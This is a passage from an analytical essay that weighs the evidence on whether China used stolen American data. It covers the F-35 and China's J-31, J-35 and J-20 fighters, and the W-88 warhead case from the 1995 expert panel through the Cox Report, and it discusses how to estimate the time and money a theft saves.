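On the day of the 2009 report, Pentagon spokesman Bryan Whitman said he was "not aware of any specific concerns", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did hackers break into a top-secret USAF program?*. Lockheed first called accounts of successful attacks on the F-35 incorrect, then changed its statement to say that, to its knowledge, nobody had breached classified information. The second statement is consistent with a large theft of unclassified files, and Defense Industry Daily pointed out at the time that the newspaper and the company could both be right.

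Officials continued to say that classified F-35 data was safe. After Der Spiegel published the slides, an American official said that classified F-35 information "is protected and remains secure". After the Australian breach, the F-35 programme's spokesman said that no classified data had been lost, and Christopher Pyne, Australia's minister for defence industry, said the material was commercial. But the Australian intelligence official who disclosed the breach described it as "extensive and extreme".

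Several journalists made the opposite mistake and wrote that the Snowden slides proved the theft of top-secret F-35 data. The presentation as a whole was top secret, but The Conversation noted that the NSA had marked each item on the slide as unclassified. That marking applies to the slide's wording and does not show how secret the stolen files were.

Officials had an interest in reassuring the governments buying the aircraft, including Australia's, but their denials are specific enough to be some evidence. If the denials are true, an analyst should not expect a Chinese fighter to reproduce the F-35's most closely held secrets, and a match in one of those would need another explanation. Unclassified information can still be restricted and useful, however. Korstian's test plan was proprietary and under export control, and Lockheed limited who could read it.

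China has denied the thefts. Its foreign ministry called the allegations groundless in January 2015.

### The two aircraft, part by part

Both aircraft have a single seat, a similar wing and two tail fins that lean outwards. Their designers aligned many of the edges on each aircraft to reflect radar in only a few directions. Shared requirements explain much of the similarity in outline, and published photographs can explain the rest. Lockheed's demonstrator for the programme flew in 2000 and the first F-35 flew in December 2006, which gave Shenyang's designers years of pictures to study.

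It would be more useful to look for a part of the shape that makes sense only on an F-35. One version, the F-35B, lands vertically using a large fan behind the cockpit, and that requirement influenced the body of all three versions. The J-31 has no such fan, so leftover space for one in its fuselage would be the kind of needless detail that copyists carry over. *The man who stole America's stealth fighter secrets for China*, from the military news site Sandboxx, and *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (2016), from the aviation trade publication AIN, both argue that Chinese designers used stolen data, but neither identifies a leftover of this kind.

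The J-31's air inlets resemble the F-35's, but published work and China's own experience explain them best. A jet engine works badly if it takes in the slow layer of air along the fuselage. Older fighters keep that air out with a gap or a plate beside the inlet, while the F-35 and J-31 use a smooth bump that pushes it aside. Lockheed flew a bump inlet on an F-16 in 1996 and patented the idea. The JF-17, a fighter that China developed with Pakistan, flew with one in April 2006, before the earliest reported F-35 intrusion. The exact curve of the J-31's bump might reveal more, but someone would have to measure it and work out how far the aircraft's speed and body shape determined it.

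The plainest difference is that the F-35 has one engine and the J-31 has two. Shenyang's first prototype used Russian RD-93 engines, each with less than half the thrust of the F-35's, and China had no engine of its own that could have powered the aircraft alone. Defense One's *US arrests Chinese aerospace exec in hacking conspiracy* (2014) noted that Chinese companies were struggling to match Western engines.

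The J-31's two engines, like the Tu-4's different engines, are therefore weak evidence against copying. But they mean Shenyang had to design the rear half of the aircraft on its own, whatever drawings it had. The engine schematics on the NSA's list had no visible effect on the design.

Both aircraft must carry weapons internally to stay stealthy, since missiles hanging under a wing reflect radar, so a shared requirement can explain why both have a weapons bay. The launcher inside the bay is better evidence of copying, because engineers can throw a missile clear of an aircraft in more than one way. The stolen F-22 presentation had cutaway drawings, schematics and tolerances for such a launcher, and its author thought a reader could reverse-engineer much of the design from them. A Chinese launcher with the same linkages would be good evidence that someone had used that file. However, it would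 be evidence of copying from the F-22 rather than the F-35, and photographs of an open bay seldom show enough detail to compare the linkages.

Sensors also have a visible part and a hidden part. The latest version of the Chinese fighter has a faceted window under its nose, where the F-35 has the window for its targeting camera. Anyone could copy the window's position and shape from photographs, and they reveal very little about the camera behind it.

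The NSA listed the number of modules in the F-35's radar as stolen, but a similar number in the J-31 would also be a weaker clue than it sounds. Designers usually place the elements about half a wavelength apart, or 1.5 centimetres for a typical fighter radar. A round antenna 70 centimetres across then has room for about 1,700, so two fighters with noses of the same width will have similar numbers. The type of module would be a better clue, but an analyst would need to open the radar to identify it.

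The outside evidence on materials hardly favours any explanation. Sandboxx treats another Chinese fighter's change to a grey like the F-22's as a likely sign of better radar-absorbing skin, but a photograph shows only a coating's colour, not its composition. Yu Long's arrest, two years after the J-31 first flew, shows that at least one person was taking American titanium data out of its owner's control.

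Software provides even less evidence. The F-35 depends on millions of lines of code, none of which is visible from outside. Intelligence agencies may learn something about a rival's software by recording its radar and radio signals, but they rarely publish the results. Without Chinese code to examine, nobody can say whether stolen data, published work or shared requirements best explains it.

People comparing photographs of the two aircraft look mostly at outline, inlets and windows, and similarities in all of these have good innocent explanations. The files known or reported to have been stolen concern radar modules, engine heating, missile launchers and test methods, which photographs don't show. A close external match therefore adds very little to the case that Shenyang used the stolen files, and a poor match would not have cleared the company.

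### Officials named a different fighter

The popular account is also weak because the officials who said in 2014 that China had used the stolen F-35 data were mostly talking about another aircraft, the J-20, which a different company makes. Carter's *Chinese Stealth Fighter Operating With Stolen U.S. Technology* relays the Washington Free Beacon's report that the Chengdu Aircraft Industry Group had used material from the 2007 intrusions to build the J-20.

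The J-20 resembles the F-35 much less than the J-31 does. It is larger than the F-35 and has two engines and canards, which are small wings ahead of the main ones. If the officials were right, the stolen data went into the aircraft that looks less like the F-35, so overall resemblance is a bad guide to where stolen data ends up.

American accounts differed on which aircraft had benefited from the stolen files. Officials linked them to the J-20, while in November 2014 the Wall Street Journal called the J-31 "the most visible fruit of Chinese cyber espionage", as quoted by DefenseMirror. Both claims could be true, because the aircraft's makers, Chengdu and Shenyang, belonged to the same state group, AVIC, and the military could have given the same files to each. But each claim needs its own evidence. The officials' statements about the J-20 don't support the claim about the J-31, and a picture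 of the J-31 shows only that it resembles the F-35.

The case for the J-20, unlike the J-31 comparison, includes an earlier and a later version of the aircraft. The J-20 first flew in January 2011, and a revised prototype appeared in early 2014. Defense One, citing the Washington Times, lists improved exhaust nozzles, modified tail fins and a new targeting system similar to the F-35's. Sandboxx adds revised inlets and dates the design changes to 2011, the year of Su's email about the giant's shoulders.

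A change that follows a theft is better evidence than a likeness that may predate it, but the evidence here is still not strong. Chengdu had been flying its own prototypes since 2011 and would have made changes after testing them, and the outside of the F-35 was on public view throughout. Sandboxx concedes that some of the changes trace back to published Chinese research. It also links the changes to Su, whereas the officials pointed to the 2007 intrusions, which began before Su's conspiracy. The only F-35 document in Su's court papers is a test plan, which doesn't explain a new tail fin.

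The Y-20 transport, which resembles the C-17, is a better case than the J-31 for tracing Su's thefts into a Chinese product. Prosecutors had far more C-17 files, including seven technical orders, the manuals for operating and maintaining the aircraft. Hackers reported entering Boeing's network in January 2010, and the Y-20 first flew three years later. However, Defense One noted that the Y-20 depended on an older Russian-designed engine.

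### Did a stealth fighter have to look like this?

People who blame espionage for the likeness say that physics did not limit designers to one shape. Sandboxx cites two American aircraft that lost competitions to Lockheed. Boeing's X-32 had a single large inlet under its nose, and Northrop's YF-23 had a diamond-shaped wing and only two tail surfaces. Experts widely regard the YF-23 as stealthier than the Lockheed aircraft that beat it.

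Doubters reply that new fighters in Turkey, South Korea and India also resemble Lockheed's, and nobody attributes all of those resemblances to theft. Sandboxx answers that the Korean and Indian programmes received engineering help from Lockheed and that Turkey began its fighter while still a partner in the F-35. This answer is strongest for South Korea. Sandboxx gives no evidence for its claim about India, and Turkey's partnership in the F-35 doesn't show that its engineers had the necessary design data.

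AIN relies on the history of the manufacturer, Shenyang, which had until then mostly built versions of Russian Sukhoi fighters. AIN saw little sign that the company could develop its own concepts. That history makes it more likely that Shenyang followed somebody else's design, but it doesn't show how Shenyang got the design. China had bought Sukhois and a licence to build them, so the company's earlier copying did not depend on stealing files over a network.

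The two sides are partly answering different questions, as an example with invented numbers shows. In it, a team that had never seen an F-35 would arrive at a similar outline 25 times in 100, a team with good photographs 80 times, and a team with photographs and stolen files 85 times. The likelihood ratio for stolen files is 0.85 ÷ 0.25, or 3.4, relative to the first team and 0.85 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.06, relative to the second.

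The YF-23 and the X-32 show that the likeness was not inevitable. They are good evidence that the first number is well below 100, and they support the view that Shenyang imitated Lockheed. But Shenyang, like the second team, could see which American design had won and what it looked like, and it needed no secrets to follow the winner. The doubters are therefore right that the likeness does not show theft, even if they are wrong to say that physics made it inevitable.

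### From the J-31 to the J-35

The J-31 of 2012 was a demonstrator, and the aircraft China now flies differs a good deal from it. Shenyang flew a carrier version, the J-35, in 2021. China showed the land-based J-35A at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, and both versions flew over Beijing in the military parade of September 2025. Later that month, the Chinese navy released footage of an electromagnetic catapult launching the J-35 from the carrier Fujian, which entered service in November 2025.

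The J-35 kept the J-31's two-engine layout. Its fins, canopy and nose differ from the first prototype's, and the naval version has folding wings and stronger landing gear. The carrier version of the F-35 also has these last two features, but they aren't evidence of copying because carrier aircraft have needed them for decades.

Anyone comparing the J-35 with the F-35 has to allow for what became public in the meantime. By 2025 Lockheed had delivered more than 1,000 F-35s, and people had photographed them from every angle at bases and air shows. A likeness that first appeared on the J-35, such as the window under the nose, is therefore weaker evidence of theft than it would have been in 2012. Analysts also have to rule out captured hardware. An F-35 fell into the South China Sea in January 2022, and the US Navy recovered the wreck in March.

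The longer development also left time for later thefts to influence the design. The Australian data was stolen too late to have influenced the first J-31, but early enough to have influenced the J-35. So far, only the order of dates suggests that it did.

### The three questions

F-35 data was stolen, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on any Chinese aircraft. Investigators found an F-35 test plan in Su's email, a Lockheed engineer recognised the text, and Su pleaded guilty. Australia confirmed a separate theft. The J-31's appearance adds almost nothing to this evidence.

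One edition of the flight test plan was certainly stolen. The leaked slides make it likely that China also obtained details of the radar and engine, since the NSA had no obvious reason to invent this in an internal briefing. Nobody has published an inventory of the remaining terabytes, and one can't be reconstructed from the Chinese fighters. It is also unknown whether the J-31, J-35 or J-20 contains any of the stolen material. Access to a Chinese radar or missile launcher, or to internal papers from Shenyang or Chengdu, could help answer that.

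Outsiders don't know how much the theft helped Shenyang. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, told a Senate hearing in 2013 that thefts of unclassified information cut the cost and time that adversaries needed for their own designs, but he was speaking generally and gave no figure for any aircraft. Lockheed spent 59,959 hours on the test plan, equal to about 30 people working for a year, but Shenyang didn't necessarily save that much time. Its aircraft and engines were different, so it would still have had to write its own plan, and stolen plans are hard to build from in any case. Calculating the time saved would require an estimate of when Shenyang would have had a comparable fighter without the stolen files, and photographs of the J-31 don't provide one.

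## Checking what the rival could have done alone: the W-88 warhead

Outsiders can only guess what Shenyang's designers would have managed without American files. In 1995 the United States government put a similar question about Chinese nuclear warheads to a group of warhead designers. They were unusually well placed to answer it, because they could judge how hard each step was and had a Chinese document containing American secrets. The case concerned the W-88, the compact thermonuclear warhead on America's Trident II submarine missiles.

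### The tests and the document

China exploded its first nuclear device in 1964 and carried out 45 tests before it stopped in July 1996. The House Select Committee's *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999), a chapter of the Cox Report, traces American suspicions to a series of tests between 1992 and 1996. China appeared to want a smaller, lighter warhead with more explosive power for its weight, and U.S. officials began to argue over whether its designers had used stolen information.

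The tests alone were weak evidence of theft. Any country with nuclear missiles has reason to want lighter warheads, which fit on smaller missiles that it can move and hide. Chinese designers had also shown that they could work quickly. The physicist Richard Garwin notes in *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads* that they tested their first thermonuclear weapon little more than two years after their first atomic bomb. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the designers had an 80% chance of producing a smaller warhead by 1996 with stolen information and a 60% chance without it. The likelihood ratio for their success is then 0.80 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.3.

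Foreign seismometers can record the force of an underground explosion, but they can't show what the device looked like. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anemic Arsenal Clouds China's Nuclear Threat* said the Chinese had "tested their version" between 1992 and 1995. Calling the device a version of an American warhead assumes China copied that warhead, which is in dispute. The same official conceded that it was very hard to work out how much had come from the United States.

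The document was much better evidence. In 1995 a "walk-in", someone who approaches an intelligence service uninvited, gave the CIA an official Chinese document marked "Secret" outside China. According to the House Select Committee, it contained specific information on the W-88 and technical information on other American warheads. If the United States had never published the W-88 information, somebody had probably leaked or stolen it. But the document did not identify the source or show that Chinese designers had used the information in the devices they tested.

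An early official statement, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, called the 1995 information "a lead, but not a smoking gun". Officials thought China had obtained the secrets in the mid-1980s, but they didn't know how, from where, or how much else it had obtained.

The House Select Committee also reported that the CIA later decided Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in. Nobody has established why China would advertise its own success. One theory is that it wanted to check whether the information was correct by watching how Washington reacted. A document that an adversary supplies on purpose can still contain genuine secrets, and American experts could compare this one with the real warhead. However, the sender chose what to put in it, so it is a poor guide to what else China had.

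### What the experts concluded in 1995

The suspicion of espionage came before the document. In April and May 1995, analysts in the intelligence office of the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, wrote two memos arguing that China had benefited from spying. The office's director, Notra Trulock, then assembled a panel of about fifteen people from the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The panel became known as the Kindred Spirit Analytical Group, after the inquiry's code name.

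The Department of Justice's *The Bellows Report* (2000), written mainly by the federal prosecutor Randy Bellows, later examined how the government had handled the case. Its sixth chapter, *The Predicate*, reconstructs the panel's work, although censors removed many passages before its public release.

Trulock asked the panel whether it could rule out espionage as a probable source of China's progress. Experts can rarely rule out espionage against a programme that large, so the question made the panel more likely to suspect it. The panel also considered whether it could rule out independent Chinese work.

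The intelligence analysts on the panel knew the secret reporting better than the weapon designers, who had built and tested dozens of warheads. As the designers caught up on the reporting, they came to dominate the discussion. One person involved told Bellows's team that the panel would have reached no consensus without the walk-in document. That would make sense if the tests alone were compatible with either explanation.

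On 8 September 1995, after arguing over individual words, the panel settled on nine short points. The designers reached a consensus, except that one dissented on two of the points. They agreed that China had obtained some classified information on the W-88, which had helped Chinese designers by showing them what was attainable and which dead ends to avoid. But the panel also concluded that China might have made the advance through its own work.

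The panel's estimate of how likely this was is less certain, because the censors removed the exact wording. In October 1995 the FBI's liaison agent at Los Alamos passed on a summary, according to which China could possibly have come up with the information without help but probably hadn't. The agent had heard it from a counterintelligence officer, who had heard it from a supervisor whose source is unknown. If the summary is accurate, the designers were more suspicious than the word "might" suggests, but they still could not rule out independent work.

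### How the finding changed on its way to the FBI

After the designers went home, the analysts who stayed in Washington returned to their original view. On 31 October 1995 the intelligence office briefed the FBI. No weapon designer attended, and the FBI never received the two-page document. According to *The Predicate*, the office presented one person's assessment as the panel's unanimous view.

The panel had found a limited loss of information that a great many people could have leaked, because the W-88 was already in service and the Navy, its contractors and several government sites held information about it. The briefing described a loss that pointed to far fewer suspects. In September 1996 a weapons scientist told the FBI how widely the information was held, but the agents did not follow it up.

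The Department of Energy's inquiry concentrated on Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the W-88, and on one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. The inquiry's May 1996 report called him the only person it had identified with the opportunity, motive and legitimate access. His name was already in the intelligence office's notes on 6 June 1995, before the panel first met. The next chapter of the Bellows report, *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, concludes that Lee warranted investigation but should never have been the sole suspect. It finds no evidence that racial bias led to his selection.

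Prosecutors later charged Lee with mishandling classified computer files, and in September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count. They never charged him with giving W-88 information to China.

The mistaken account also came to look better supported than it was. In 1997 the CIA spent two weeks on its own review of China's warheads, without addressing the panel's findings or interviewing its experts. Someone then cut much of the qualifying language to shorten the paper. The CIA attached a summary of the case by the FBI, which had learned about it from the Department of Energy. A reader could therefore have counted three agencies in agreement when two of them were relying on the same briefing, which *The Predicate* calls circular reasoning.

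The FBI began to recognise the error only in March 1999, when agents visiting Sandia happened to speak to a former member of the panel. *The Predicate* says the FBI had spent almost three years investigating "the wrong crime". A new search then found widely distributed papers containing the lost information, some from before 1984, the earliest date the panel had considered. The panel had therefore also underestimated the exposure. By 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the investigation had shifted to missile secrets and the Defense Department.

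### The Cox Report and the damage assessment

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to examine launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets. The committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories in October, finished a classified report in January 1999 and published a censored version on 25 May.

The committee had also recommended a damage assessment by the intelligence agencies. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), issued on 21 April, contains its public findings. Robert Walpole, a senior intelligence officer, led the team that wrote the assessment, though people often attribute it to Admiral David Jeremiah. Jeremiah chaired a panel of six outside experts who reviewed the work and agreed with it.

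Walpole's team found that China had obtained classified nuclear weapons information by espionage, and that this had "probably accelerated" its development of future weapons. But the team also listed other sources of Chinese progress: contact with American and other foreign scientists, conferences and publications, leaks to the press, declassified American information, and China's own work. It concluded that the "relative contribution of each cannot be determined."

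The team had access to secret intelligence and to weapon designers from the national laboratories, so a shortage of documents does not fully explain why it could not separate the contributions of espionage, published research and China's own work. Different sources can supply the same fact. A Chinese designer might calculate a result, find support for it in a published paper and then see it confirmed in a stolen file. The finished warhead would be the same whichever came first. Even a complete list of the stolen files would not show which of them had changed a decision.

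In his chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who had advised the government on nuclear weapons, compared the Cox Report with the damage assessment. The two government accounts agree that China spied but differ on nearly every other point.

| Point | Cox Report | Damage assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What China obtained | Classified information on seven American warheads | Classified information, full extent unknown |
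| Blueprints | Claims stolen "design information" without specifying drawings | Unknown whether China had any |
| Quality of the result | Design information on a par with America's | Significant deficiencies remain in China's programme |
| Benefit to China | Years of effort saved | Programme probably accelerated, no figure given |
| Forces in service | The next generation will exploit stolen information | No apparent modernisation so far |

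The Cox committee endorsed its report unanimously, but one member, John Spratt, a South Carolina Democrat, soon published a long statement disputing many of its main conclusions. The Arms Control Association's *Hyping Chinese Espionage* highlights his point that the committee had no evidence that China had obtained blueprints or detailed engineering specifications for any American thermonuclear warhead. A presidential advisory panel led by former senator Warren Rudman harshly criticized security at the Department of Energy, but it also complained that "possible damage has been minted as probable disaster".

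Censorship makes the Cox Report hard to judge, since the committee may have had evidence that it could not publish. Panofsky and the Arms Control Association criticised the public version. The best reason to prefer the damage assessment is that Walpole's team had seen the secret evidence and still reached more cautious conclusions, and Jeremiah's panel agreed with them.

### Why China might not want a W-88

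Panofsky found nothing in the public reports that traced a Chinese warhead to a particular American secret. American experts believed that the device China had tested was larger than the W-88, and Panofsky rejected Cox's description of it as a "knock-off". He thought it extremely improbable that any country would copy a warhead from partial information without drawings, and more plausible that China would improve its own designs by applying similar basic ideas.

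He also argued that China could not field a new generation of warheads without testing them, and that it had promised in 1996 to stop testing. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, made a similar argument about Lee's computer files, writing that no nation would stockpile a weapon it had designed with another nation's computer codes.

Garwin went further. In his judgement China would not build a W-88 even if it had complete plans, and trusted them, for both the warhead and the cone that protects it on re-entry. His reasons were mostly about what China needed:

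- The W-88 fits inside a very slender cone, which makes it more accurate. The United States wanted that accuracy to destroy missile silos. China had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States and threatened cities with them, so it had little use for such accuracy.
- The slender cone imposes compromises on the warhead inside. China would have paid for those compromises without needing the benefit.
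- Putting several warheads on one missile makes that missile a more attractive target for a first strike. Decoys would be a cheaper way to get past American missile defences.
- China would also have had to reproduce much of the supporting equipment, which may be harder than the explosive parts.
- It would have needed to test the result before relying on it.

The argument about accuracy is persuasive for China in 1999, but it depends on the size and purpose of the Chinese force, both of which can change. Garwin said that the calculation would be different if China built enough warheads to threaten American silos. His conclusion also does not cover the possibility Panofsky raised, that China could use what it learned about the W-88 in a warhead of its own.

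### A missing copy is weak evidence

If Garwin was right, we can learn almost nothing about whether China stole the W-88 design from the fact that it did not build one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would have a 2 in 100 chance of building a replica if it had every detail, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving at the same weapon independently. The absence of a replica then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.9999, or about 0.98. An analyst who had put the chance of theft at 50 per cent should lower it only to about 49.5 per cent.

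A replica, however, would have a ratio of 0.02 ÷ 0.0001, or 200. The two results differ so much because a thief with good reasons not to copy usually won't build a replica, while an independent designer will almost never produce one.

The damage assessment reported that China had been able for many years to put several separately aimed warheads on its largest missile, but had not done so. The Pentagon did not report such warheads on that missile until 2015. An observer who judged China's knowledge by its deployed weapons would have underestimated it for well over a decade.

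The Cox Report also alleged that China had stolen information about the W-70, an American neutron bomb (a warhead with increased radiation). China tested a neutron bomb in 1988, but according to Panofsky it never deployed one, so whatever it stole or worked out for itself did not reach its arsenal. A rival may steal a design, test something similar and be satisfied with the result, but still decide that it has no use for the weapon.

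The 1995 panel thought China had learned what was attainable. A laboratory that knows a compact warhead is possible can fund its development more confidently, and the resulting weapon may have no recognisably American features.

The missing copy is still not evidence for theft. If finding a replica would raise the odds of theft, failing to find one must lower them, at least slightly. An analyst who treats a copy as proof of theft and the lack of one as proof of concealment has made the accusation impossible to test.

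### Was there only one logical way?

Chinese weapon designers have reportedly said that their approach was the only logical way to reduce a warhead's diameter. The claim is hard to trace to a named designer or a dated statement, so its original wording and context are uncertain. Chinese designers would also have reason to make it whether or not they had help. It is still worth testing, because if it is true, the shared approach is convergent design and no sign of theft.

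The American findings don't fit the claim well. The 1995 panel thought the lost information had helped China avoid blind alleys, and the damage assessment said espionage had let China avoid "less promising approaches". Both imply that a competent designer could have tried something else, so China's gain may have been knowing which approach to take. An approach can also look like the only logical one after somebody has shown that it works.

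American history is ambiguous on whether a rival could have reached the design alone. Agnew wrote that Los Alamos carried out the basic test for the W-88 while he was director in the 1970s, decades after the first American thermonuclear weapon. The delay could mean that the design was less logical than claimed, but the Americans may not have needed such a narrow warhead until they wanted very accurate missiles with several warheads each.

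Comparing other countries' warheads would be a better test, but no other nuclear power offers a clean comparison. Britain worked closely with the American laboratories, the Soviet Union spied on them from the start, and France received American advice, so a similar French or Russian warhead would not show that designers arrive at the same design on their own.

American experts were not unanimous either. In August 1995 the FBI's liaison agent reported, second-hand, that people at Livermore and the CIA thought China could reasonably have done the work on its own. Those at Los Alamos disagreed. They had designed the W-88, so they knew best how difficult it had been, but they may also have overestimated how difficult it would be for anyone else.

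Even if the claim is true, it explains only the tests. Two laboratories may be forced towards the same general approach, but they are much less likely to arrive independently at the details of a particular American warhead. The walk-in's document contained information specific to the W-88, so it would still be evidence that China had obtained American secrets.

### The recent case for a debt to American designs

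The argument reopened in 2026, when the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang published *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapons Development and Testing*. Mark Schneider uses the book in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* (2026) to argue that China may have drawn substantially on American designs. Schneider is a former Pentagon official who wants the United States to resume nuclear testing.

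According to Schneider, Zhang describes two compact warheads that China had developed and tested by 1996, one for the DF-31 missile and one for the later DF-41. Zhang rates the first as about 80 per cent as efficient as the W-88, and the second as about 90 per cent as efficient as the W-76, another Trident warhead. Schneider suggests that they could be Chinese versions of the W-88 and W-76, adapted to China's needs.

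The dates fit his theory, since American officials believed that China had obtained the W-88 information in the mid-1980s and the relevant tests followed within about ten years. The DF-31 also fits because it is a mobile missile, and according to the damage assessment, the need for a mobile force had increased China's interest in lighter warheads. A Chinese weapon that borrowed American ideas without copying the W-88 would be consistent with the 1995 panel's findings, Panofsky's view of how China might use the information, and Garwin's prediction that China would not build a replica.

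Zhang's account also weakens some of the reassurance offered in 1999. Panofsky described Chinese designs as considerably less advanced than American ones, and thought China could hardly deploy a new generation of warheads once it had stopped testing. If Zhang is right, China had already tested the warheads it needed. In February 2026, American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. If they are right, the test ban has restrained China less than Panofsky and Garwin hoped.

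Similar efficiency is weak evidence of copying. Every designer of missile warheads tries to get more explosive power from less weight, and two teams can reach similar figures with different designs. Schneider compares the warheads' performance but doesn't identify any unusual detail that the American and Chinese ones share. He writes only that the Chinese warheads "could be" versions of the American ones.

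Zhang largely denies that China gained much from espionage. His efficiency figures could be right even if his view of espionage is wrong, particularly if he relied on Chinese designers who wanted credit for their work. But Schneider needs evidence for accepting the figures while rejecting that view, and the figures themselves don't provide it. They may even support the designers' account, since a laboratory that had reached that efficiency by 1996 was more capable than many Western analysts had supposed.

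Dated records from the Chinese laboratories would be better evidence than the finished warheads. If designers were already working on the same approach before the mid-1980s, the stolen W-88 information can't have given them the idea, though it may have encouraged them to continue. If they were working on a different approach and switched soon after China obtained the information, the case that they used it would be much stronger.

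Without those records, analysts can watch what China tries to collect next. The CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999) reports that Jeremiah's panel saw major gaps in China's weapons programme and recommended looking for Chinese efforts to fill them. If China kept searching for a particular manufacturing method, for example, that would suggest its engineers had not yet mastered it, whatever designs they already had.

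## Estimating how much stolen information helped

The time a theft saved is the gap between when the rival reached a capability and when it would have reached it without the theft. If a country fields a radar in 2010 that it would otherwise have fielded in 2014, the theft saved it four years. Investigators can often find out the actual date, but they can only estimate the counterfactual one. Even the American team that assessed the W-88 loss gave no figure for the time saved.

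### Using ranges

In a hypothetical case, outsiders first see a rival's new missile in 2021, but crews may have had it since 2019. Engineers think that without the stolen files the rival would have fielded it between 2021 and 2031. The midpoints of the two ranges are 2020 and 2026, so the best single estimate is that the theft saved six years. The saving could be anywhere from zero (2021 − 2021) to 12 years (2031 − 2019), a range twice as wide as the estimate itself.

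Better information about the actual date would hardly narrow the estimate. If a defector revealed that the missile entered service in 2020, the range would still be between 1 and 11 years. The remaining uncertainty comes from the counterfactual date, which depends on how good the rival's engineers were, how much its government would have spent, and what else they could have bought, read or stolen. A rival that failed to steal a file might have found the same information in a journal six months later. An analyst who leaves out such alternatives will overstate the benefit.

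The estimate also depends on which milestone the analyst uses. The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, first flew in December 1968, two months before the Anglo-French Concorde, whose designs Soviet intelligence had been collecting. But it carried passengers for less than a year, in 1977 and 1978. An analyst who compared first flights would credit espionage with much more than one who compared dates of reliable service. It is best to define the capability before looking at the dates, and to allow for a negative estimate, since a stolen design can slow engineers down if their factories cannot make it.

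### What stolen files leave out

Some scholars think theft saves very little time on modern weapons. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that imitating them no longer saves time or money. They say that Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought before the First World War, but that China has struggled to match American fighters despite its spying.

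Andrea and Mauro Gilli explain in The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) that a thief with a complete set of files still lacks the engineers' tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by doing the work and don't fully write down. The original owner can lose this knowledge too. When the United States began refurbishing Trident warheads in the 1990s, it could not reproduce a material code-named Fogbank that it had made in the 1980s, because the people who knew how had retired or moved on without leaving records. Making it again took $69 million and more than a decade.

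A thief also needs suppliers who can work to the same standard. An error of a tenth of a millimetre in a part can make a jet engine stall. The Gillis add in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1 per cent chance of failure is too high for a fighter with only one engine. To make sense of stolen data, a rival also needs test facilities similar to those of the United States, which has a laboratory for exposing aircraft to extreme weather and a vast test range in Nevada.

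Software needs testing as well. In the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, the Gillis give an example of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a fighter with a million lines would have 5,900 defects, and modern fighters have several million lines. A thief who adapted stolen code to different engines and sensors would introduce new defects.

The Gillis make an exception for a country that is "almost there", with only one or a few problems left to solve. The last stage of a project can be very expensive. Engineers on the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, estimated that the final 10 per cent of the work took 40 per cent of the money. A stolen manufacturing method could save a country a lot at that stage but might be useless to one that had barely started.

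The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects to the battleship comparison. The Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies in a new way, while stealth came out of advanced research. Precision-guided weapons would be a closer modern equivalent, and China seems to have mastered those better than stealth. If so, how much a thief gains depends on the kind of weapon, and stealth fighters are among the hardest to copy.

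A bigger problem with using China's failure to catch up as evidence is that it compares China with the United States, when the benefit of theft is the difference between China with the stolen files and China without them. In an interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), the Gillis regard China as an easy case for the view that espionage closes the gap. They reason that if even China can't close it this way, poorer countries with fewer spies probably can't either. But a country that would have been 15 years behind, and is 10 years behind because of theft, has gained five years without catching up.

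Some of the evidence is also out of date. In 2019 the Gillis cited China's failure to produce powerful, reliable fighter engines, but by 2021 China was flying J-20s with engines of its own, though this doesn't show that theft produced them. Testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (2014) credited China's progress to sustained investment, better manufacturing and "a healthy dose of espionage". MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of China's current military capability to absorbing foreign technology, but that includes purchases, reverse engineering and the use of civilian industry as well as theft.

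The Gillis explain convincingly why an adversary can't quickly turn stolen files into a finished weapon, but their evidence doesn't fully support their claim that imitation no longer saves time or money.

### Benefits that don't show in the product

Theft can save money even if it saves no time. The F-117 engineers estimated that the first 90 per cent of the work took 60 per cent of the budget. A thief who got no help with the last 10 per cent could still save part of that 60 per cent and spend it on something else. Neither the finished aircraft nor its completion date would show the saving.

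The panel that studied the W-88 loss concluded that knowing what failed is also useful. A team may benefit from skipping an unpromising alloy or wing shape even without the victim's suppliers or test ranges. The Gillis' objections hardly apply to countermeasures, because jamming a radar takes much less industry than building one. But a calculation of the time a rival saved on its own radar leaves countermeasures out, so an analyst has to estimate their effect separately, as a loss to the victim.

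Stolen information can also change how a rival uses the weapons it already has. John Walker, an American naval officer, sold secrets to the Soviet Union for about 17 years until his arrest in 1985. Cote (2000), in *The Third Battle*, a history of American anti-submarine warfare, reports that Soviet exercises shifted in the late 1970s towards protecting missile submarines near home. The change puzzled American naval intelligence until it learned that Walker's spy ring had shown Moscow how easily American submarines could follow Soviet ones. Longer-range missiles had also made it possible for the missile submarines to stay near home, so Walker's information was probably not the only reason for the change.

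### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

Soviet submarines became much quieter at about the time Soviet buyers obtained Western machines for cutting propellers. The machines were sold illegally rather than stolen, but how much they helped can be estimated in the same way, and the dates are unusually well documented.

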